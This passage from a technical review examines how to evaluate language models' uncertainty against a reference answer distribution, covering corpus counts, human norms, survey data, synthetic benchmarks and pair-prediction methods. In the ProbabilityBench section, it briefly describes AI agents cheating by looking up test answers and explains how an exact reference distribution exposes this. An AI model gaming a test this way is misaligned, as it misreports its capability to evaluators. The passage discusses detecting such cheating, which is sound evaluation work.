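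This assumes that p* is equally reliable for both models, which may be wrong. Tomov and colleagues suggest that the small model often hasn't learned any of the correct answers and produces scattered wrong ones, so its entropy and its KL divergence are both high. Detecting this failure requires a list of correct answers, but the probabilities p* assigns to them hardly matter. A larger model has learned more of the answers, so more of its measured divergence depends on how it divides its probability among them, and errors in p* can distort it more. The result for the small model is therefore good evidence that the answer lists contain useful information, but much weaker evidence that the corpus counts do.

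Replacing the corpus makes little difference to the scores. For Gemma 12B, semantic entropy scores 0.55 on MAQA* with counts from Wikipedia, 0.55 with RedPajama and 0.53 with the Pile. On AmbigQA*, the scores are 0.66, 0.65 and 0.60. This similarity offers limited reassurance. If missing answers dominate the divergence, different weights would be unlikely to change the scores much. All three versions also use the same program to match the model's answers to the list, so they share its errors.

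In the Dirichlet check, which treats p* as uncertain, semantic entropy's score falls from 0.55 to 0.50 on MAQA* and from 0.66 to 0.56 on AmbigQA* when each passage counts once. Tomov and colleagues take this as support for their conclusion, but it also shows that the scores depend on how the counts are used. On AmbigQA*, this change removes more than half of the measure's advantage over chance, even though the model, answers and counts stay the same. A better p* might also raise the scores.

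Errors in p* affect both the probes' training target and their final test. The probes also have less training data on MAQA*. They train on two thirds of the questions at a time, which is 312 for MAQA* and roughly 1,300 for the 2,000 questions from TriviaQA. But too little training data can't be the whole explanation, since the neural network probe still scores only 0.61 to 0.62 on AmbigQA*, which provides about 1,700 training questions.

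### Results from tests without p*

*Why Don't You Know?* (2026) tests the same kinds of measures using only lists of correct answers. It takes questions from MAQA and rewrites each in several ways, including one version with a single right answer and another that accepts any of several, such as "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War." After people checked the questions, 539 of each kind remained, on matching subjects. Comparing these matched questions is fairer than comparing TriviaQA with MAQA*, which differ in much more than the number of answers.

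The test measures whether uncertainty is higher when the model's answer is wrong. Its score, AUROC, is the probability that a wrong answer has higher uncertainty than a right one, so 0.5 is again chance level. The table compares the AUROC for semantic entropy with the concordance scores that Tomov and colleagues report for the same instruction-tuned models.

| Model | AUROC, one right answer | AUROC, several right answers | Concordance on MAQA* |
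|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.53 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.55 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.85 | 0.65 | not tested |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.73 | 0.62 | not tested |

For the three smaller models, semantic entropy predicts fairly well whether an answer is right, but it barely predicts the distance from p*. The questions come from the same source, so most of the difference probably comes from what is being predicted. To get a low KL divergence on MAQA*, a model has to give all the correct answers in the right proportions, whereas any one correct answer is enough to be marked right.

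The larger models do show a real decline. GPT-4.1 answered only 44 of the multi-answer questions wrongly, so part of its drop could be chance, but the drop for Llama 3.3 70B is much too large to be chance. *Why Don't You Know?* suggests that smaller models may know only one valid answer and repeat it, while larger models know several and spread their probability over them. This spread raises their measured uncertainty even when they make no mistake. Gemma's scores on MAQA* also fall with model size, and this pattern appears without any corpus counts.

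The newer models GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6 have the same problem. Their token probabilities aren't available, so the study could apply only uncertainty measures that use the text of their answers. It scored each measure by how much it helps a user decide which answers to discard as most uncertain, on a scale where 0 is no better than discarding at random and 1 is ideal. One measure of agreement between sampled answers scored 0.69 for GPT-5.4 on questions with one right answer, but only 0.27 on questions with several. For GPT-5.6, the score fell from 0.62 to 0.18.

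Yang and colleagues had concluded more optimistically from the original MAQA that entropy and consistency remain useful when a question has several answers. They asked models to list all the answers and used uncertainty to predict whether the listed answers were correct. On questions about world knowledge, the AUROC of entropy fell from 0.72 to 0.64 for a small Qwen model but stayed at 0.69 for Mistral 7B. A model that lists every answer doesn't have to choose between them, which avoids much of the spread across answers that causes problems when a model may give only one.

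Researchers can also evaluate measures of aleatoric uncertainty without p*. *From Answers to Interpretations* (2026) tests whether the measures give higher scores to ambiguous questions than to clear ones, which requires only a label for each question. This test can't show whether a measure gets the amount of ambiguity right.

### Counts as ambiguity in the world

Mukherjee and colleagues use both datasets to test a way around the non-identifiability result. They add two separate parts to a small language model, one that learns to predict the model's errors and one that learns to predict how ambiguous the input is. On MAQA*, the two estimates have a rank correlation of only 0.07, compared with 0.82 when both come from semantic entropy.

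In their revision, Tomov and colleagues assume only that an answer's probability correlates with its frequency in the training data. Mukherjee and colleagues go further in interpreting the counts. They argue that when several answers often occur with a question's keywords, the question is genuinely ambiguous because "different valid answers exist in the world".

The answer list already shows that several valid answers exist. The counts add only a degree of ambiguity, which need not reflect anything outside the text. With the Wikipedia counts, the fire triangle question has an entropy of 1.09. If Wikipedia mentioned fuel ten times as often, the entropy would fall to 0.52, although a fire would still need fuel, heat and oxygen. Mukherjee and colleagues list some of these problems as limitations, including Wikipedia's uneven coverage and the low weight of rare but correct answers.

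Their ambiguity estimates have a rank correlation with the entropy of p* of 0.45 on MAQA* and 0.42 on AmbigQA*, about twice as high as for semantic entropy. How to interpret these correlations depends on whether the model was trained on those same entropies, and the paper is inconsistent about this. The main text treats them as separate from the training target, but the caption of a settings table describes them as the target. A version of the model without two of its components reached 0.91 on MAQA*, which would be very surprising if it had not been trained on them. If they were the target, the correlations show that a model can learn to predict the entropy of Wikipedia counts from a question, but not that this entropy is the true ambiguity.

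To get around the proof, any method needs information about p* from outside the answer distribution. If that information comes from corpus counts, the model also learns their errors, and a test against the same counts won't detect them.

Mukherjee and colleagues also measure how well uncertainty predicts wrong answers, which requires p* only to sort the questions by ambiguity. On MAQA*, the AUROC of semantic entropy falls from 0.74 on questions where the entropy of p* is below 0.5 to 0.52 where it is 1.5 or more. The AUROC of their own method falls from 0.76 to 0.65. These declines are consistent with the other evidence, but the exact figures are doubtful because one table gives semantic entropy an overall score of 0.63 on this dataset and another gives it 0.74.

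## What else could serve as the reference distribution?

Researchers can replace text counts with people's answers, official statistics or probabilities they set themselves in invented tasks. These distributions have a clearer meaning than Wikipedia counts, but each kind suits only some of the questions in MAQA* and AmbigQA*.

### Asking people

The most direct method is to ask many people the same question and use the share who give each answer as p*. For example, *Structurally Separated Uncertainty in Supervised Latent Variable Models* uses annotators' labels as p* for restaurant reviews and posts that may contain hate speech. If half the annotators call a review positive and half don't, that disagreement is much of what we mean by calling the review ambiguous.

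*ProbabilityBench* (Dai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) points out that these references use a limited number of annotations and can depend on how the researchers collected them. If 60% of all possible annotators would call a review positive, the share in a sample of five has a standard error of 0.22, and in a sample of 50 it is still 0.07. In the Provo Corpus, about 40 people supplied the next word of each passage, which is probably the closest human equivalent of what a base model does. But even 40 responses will often miss a rare answer.

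For questions such as "Name a tree", the reference could come from psychologists' category-production norms, which record what people say when asked to list members of a category. Parikh compared models' answers in the One-Word Census with the first answers that US undergraduates gave around 2004, and found the models' answers more concentrated in 18 of 20 categories. On average, the most popular answer made up 69% of the models' replies and 36% of the students'. Oak made up 95% of the models' trees and 31% of the students'. Orange was the first fruit named by 14% of the students, but it was the answer in only 3 of 828 model replies.

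Norms measure which answers come to mind, and this depends on who is answering. When the category was countries, 66% of the students named the United States. The models named it in two of 820 replies, and named Japan, France and Canada more often. If we used the norms as p*, the models' pooled replies would have a KL divergence of at least 3.3, mostly because they name the United States much less often than American students do.

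The spread in the norms also comes from differences between people. Each student might give the same answer every time, so it isn't obvious that a single model should vary as much as a whole group. Parikh partly addresses this by giving each model one vote, its most frequent answer, in the 14 categories with full human data. The top answer took 75% of the models' votes, compared with 34% of the students'. This shows that the models resemble each other more than the students do, but it doesn't show what any one model knows.

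### Survey records

When p* is supposed to be a rate in the world, the best source is usually a record of what happened. *Evaluating language models as risk scores* (Cruz, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2024) introduced FolkTexts, a software package that turns the American Community Survey into questions for language models. The survey covers about 3.2 million people. In the main test, the prompt lists ten facts about a person, such as age and place of birth, and asks whether their income is above or below $50,000. These facts don't settle the answer, so a good model should often give an intermediate probability.

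Nobody can observe one person's true probability of earning more than $50,000. Cruz and colleagues therefore check calibration. They sort people into ten groups by the model's probability and compare each group's average probability with the share who earn more than $50,000. The calibration error is the average gap, weighted by group size.

Measuring calibration error is a weaker test than comparing a model's probabilities with p*. About 37% of the people in the test earned more than $50,000, so a model that gave everyone a probability of 0.37 would have a calibration error of 0 even though it didn't distinguish higher earners from lower earners.

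They measured the model's probabilities in two ways. They took the next-token probabilities of the answer letters, averaged over both orders of the options, and they separately asked the model to state a number between 0 and 1. The table shows some of the calibration errors.

| Model | From the answer letters | From a stated number |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B, base | 0.20 | 0.27 |
| Llama 3 70B, instruction-tuned | 0.27 | 0.25 |
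| Mixtral 8x22B, base | 0.17 | 0.13 |
| Mixtral 8x22B, instruction-tuned | 0.21 | 0.11 |
| GPT-4o mini (instruction-tuned) | 0.24 | 0.05 |

With the answer letters, base models tended to stay too close to 0.5, while instruction-tuned models were overconfident. Stating a number helped most of the tuned models, sometimes a lot. These models are from 2024, but the result affects how we interpret the near-zero entropy that Tomov and colleagues found after instruction tuning, because a tuned model may have information about a distribution that its answers don't show. For example, a model that always answers "Elsa" might still give a sensible estimate of how many people would answer "Anna".

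Survey records exist only for questions that somebody has paid to investigate. Prescription records could give the share of patients who take each diabetes drug, at least for one country and year. But some questions, such as one asking for the parts of the fire triangle (heat, fuel and oxygen), have no such shares for a survey to measure.

### Distributions set in advance

Researchers who create the training data themselves can know p* exactly. Krestnikov's synthetic training texts, for example, contain each correct and wrong solution at a set frequency. Synthetic data is the best way to learn how frequency affects a model, but the models trained on it are usually small and the facts are invented.

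Dai and colleagues set the probabilities of cases that appear in the prompt. They wrote three simulated worlds, about peer review, company defaults and an AI system that may be leaking a secret. In each world, a fixed rule determines the outcome from a set of factors, and the model reads a memo that reveals only some of them. The probability of an outcome is the total probability of all the hidden states that would lead to it:

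P(outcome | memo) = Σ P(hidden state | memo), summed over the hidden states that produce the outcome

For one healthcare company with strong cash flow in a shrinking economy, the exact probability of default is 0.123. The memo describing the company doesn't include this number, so the model has to estimate it from other memos with known outcomes. In a comparison of 16 models, each given 25 such examples per case, GPT-5.6 Terra came closest to the true probabilities in the peer review world, and Sonnet 5.5 came closest in the other two.

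An exact p* also makes cheating detectable. Suppose the healthcare company defaults, and an AI agent learns this by looking up the test answers. Its answer of "default" matches the recorded outcome but scores only 0.123 against the true probability. Agents that looked up the answers could reach perfect accuracy on the recorded outcomes while their average score against the true probabilities stayed below the best achievable from the memos.

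ProbabilityBench measures how well a model infers probabilities from examples, not what it learned in pre-training. If the prompt states the distribution, the model doesn't even need to infer it. In *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models*, Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models for one random number from a named distribution, such as a Poisson distribution with a given mean. The named distribution is p*, and comparing it with 1,000 separate replies shows how close the model gets.

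They also trained the models to match the target distribution more closely. One method converts the target into a probability for each next token. Suppose the valid replies are 10, 12 and 20, with probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, and each digit is a token. The target for the first token is then 0.5 for "1" and 0.5 for "2". After "1", the target is 0.4 for "0" and 0.6 for "2". The other method trains on replies drawn at random from the target distribution.

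Both methods worked about equally well. They reduced the error by a median factor of two to four on 12 kinds of distribution that were not in the training data. The error is the average distance between the model's numbers and where they should fall, relative to the width of the target distribution. The training sometimes made models worse at arithmetic. It also made answers more varied for requests such as naming a random city, but these requests have no stated target, so more variety doesn't necessarily mean better proportions.

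A target distribution stated in the prompt could help to interpret results on MAQA*. If a model can't produce Elsa and Anna in a 67:33 ratio even when asked to, its failure to produce that ratio without the instruction is poor evidence that it doesn't know the ratio.

### Counting the text a model was trained on

If p* is meant to be the learner's distribution, the counts should come from the model's own training text. *LMEnt* makes this possible on a small scale. It includes 12 models, with 170 million to 1 billion parameters, trained only on its labelled corpus of English Wikipedia (3.6 billion tokens), so the corpus counts describe the text these models actually learned from.

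The labels cover about 400 million mentions, including indirect ones. In an article about the American football player Josh Allen, for example, "Buffalo" sometimes means the city and sometimes his team, the Buffalo Bills, who are also called "the team". As searches returned more passages, over 97% of those found through the labels were still correct, while the share for string search fell to as low as 27%. Researchers can also look up when each passage appeared in a model's training.

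This removes the doubts about the corpus, but not those about proportionality. The models learned facts better when the text named the entities explicitly, so two answers with equal counts could get unequal probabilities if writers more often refer to one of them with a pronoun such as "she".

The models are also weak. They correctly answered only 7.4% of the questions from *When Not to Trust Language Models*, but 66% of those whose subject and answer often appear together. A test of proportions would have to use very common facts, because otherwise wrong answers would dominate the KL divergence.

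### Replacing p* with two answers

Another option is to do without p*. Ilia and Aziz (2024), in *Variability Need Not Imply Error*, sample ten answers from a model, have a judge decide whether each is acceptable, and use the acceptable share as a measure of confidence. Their example is "What is a date?", which could be about a fruit or a day. This share estimates the total probability of correct answers, and with models of up to 30 billion parameters it predicted errors better than semantic entropy did. It depends on a reliable judge, though, and doesn't measure the proportions of different acceptable answers, so a model that always answers "Elsa" gets a perfect score.

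In *Experts Don't Cheat*, Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024) found a way to measure errors in the proportions using only pairs of answers. Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues (2024) explain the idea in *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* with X-rays of bones that may need a cast. Suppose a model can't tell a large group of scans apart and gives each a 50% chance of needing a cast. Every scan may be ambiguous, with any doctor equally likely to say yes or no. Or half the scans may clearly need a cast and the rest clearly not need one, but the model hasn't learned the difference.

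With one doctor's opinion per scan, half the opinions are "yes" whether the scans are ambiguous or clear, so nobody can tell which they are. A second independent opinion on each scan makes it possible to tell, because the doctors disagree about half of the ambiguous scans and none of the clear ones.

Johnson and colleagues turn this into a method for training a model:

1. Collect two independent answers to each training question.
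2. Train the model to predict one answer from the question, and then the other from the question and the first answer.
3. For a new question, put the model's own answer y in the place of the first answer, and see how much more probable y becomes as the second.

If the model already knows the true distribution, seeing someone else's answer tells it nothing new. If y becomes more probable, the model was missing something. With p₁ as its probability before it sees an answer and p₂ as its probability afterwards, the estimated error is

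V(y) = p₁(y) × [p₂(y | y) − p₁(y)]

Suppose 90% of doctors would recommend a cast for half of the scans, and 10% would for the other half. A model that can't tell the two halves apart gives "yes" a probability of 0.5. Two doctors shown the same scan both say yes with a probability of (0.9² + 0.1²)/2 = 0.41, so after one "yes" the probability of another is 0.41/0.5 = 0.82. The formula gives V = 0.5 × (0.82 − 0.5) = 0.16. This equals the squared error, because the model's 0.5 is always 0.4 away from the true probability, and 0.4² = 0.16.

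The formula works because two independent answers are both y with probability p*(y)². Across questions the model can't distinguish, a calibrated model's p₁(y) is the average of p*(y), and p₁(y) × p₂(y | y) is the average of p*(y)². So V is the average of the squares minus the square of the average, which is the variance of p*(y) around the model's prediction. This is consistent with the proof that the error in an answer distribution can't be determined from that distribution alone, because the pairs of answers add information the distribution doesn't contain.

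Johnson and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10H, a set of photographs each labeled by more than 50 people. They trained on two random labels per photograph and used the full set only to check the result. The table compares each method's estimated error with the actual squared error, summed over the possible labels. In the harder version, they scrambled the middle of each image and added extra classes.

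| Method | Estimated | Actual | Estimated, harder version | Actual, harder version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pair prediction (best version) | 0.054 | 0.052 | 0.153 | 0.150 |
| Disagreement among eight models | 0.014 | 0.053 | 0.014 | 0.148 |

The ensemble's error almost tripled on the harder images, but its estimate didn't change.

They also trained a language model with 19 million parameters to make true statements about the digits of pi, such as whether a digit is even. For this task, they used the ratio p₁(y) / p₂(y | y). If the model is calibrated, the chance that an answer is false is on average at most 1 minus this ratio. The bound mostly held, but some ratios were above 1, which is impossible for a calibrated model. The method therefore depends on good calibration over pairs of whole answers, which is difficult to achieve even in this simple task.

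Pair prediction removes the need to estimate p*, but researchers still have to decide whose answers to collect. Pairs of answers from doctors would show how far the model is from what doctors say, and pairs of Wikipedia passages would show how far it is from what Wikipedia's editors write. The two answers in each pair must also be independent. Two passages from the same article tend to agree, which would make the model's error look larger than it is.

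Ahdritz and colleagues extended the method from pairs to any number of answers, k. More answers show more about how p* varies, though two are enough for measures based on squared probabilities. One of their procedures needs a number of examples that grows with the number of possible answers to the power of k. With four possible answers, that power is 16 for pairs and 1,024 for sets of five. They also note that some outcomes, such as what happens to a patient, occur only once, so no second answer exists.

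Ciosek, Rafiee and colleagues (2026), in *The Minimax Rate of Perturbed Second-Order Calibration*, studied how many pairs it takes to check whether a model's estimate of its own error is right. They considered questions with two possible answers and added a little random noise to the model's outputs. The uncertainty of the check then shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of pairs, so halving it takes about four times as many pairs. They prove that no method can do much better.

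Pairs could also test existing models on MAQA*, without any special training. Ask two people each question, call their answers y₁ and y₂, and calculate

D = [1 if y₁ = y₂, otherwise 0] − p(y₁) − p(y₂) + Σ p(y)²

where p is the model's distribution. On average, D equals Σ [p*(y) − p(y)]², the squared distance between the model and the people. If 67% of people would say Elsa and a model gives her 0.95, the average is 0.16.

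A single D is almost pure noise, so only the average over many questions is informative. With MAQA*'s 468 questions, one pair each and two equally likely answers per question, the standard error would be about 0.02. Typical errors below about 0.15 per answer would then be hard to distinguish from chance. Still, 936 answers are not expensive to collect, and the result wouldn't depend on keywords, passage counts or a fixed answer list.

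The choice of reference depends on what one wants to know about the model:

| Reference | Question it can answer |
|---|---|
| Labels from many people | Is the model uncertain about the same cases that divide people? |
| Category-production norms | Do models' answers vary as much as people's? |
| Surveys and official records | Do the model's probabilities match rates in the world? |
| Training text with fixed counts | How does frequency in training affect a model's probabilities? |
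| Simulated cases | Can the model infer probabilities from examples? |
| A distribution stated in the prompt | Can the model give answers in the proportions requested? |
| Counts from the model's own training text | Do the model's probabilities follow the frequencies it learned from? |
| A judge of acceptable answers | How often is the model right, whichever answer it gives? |
| Pairs of independent answers | How far is the model, on average, from the people or process that gave the answers? |
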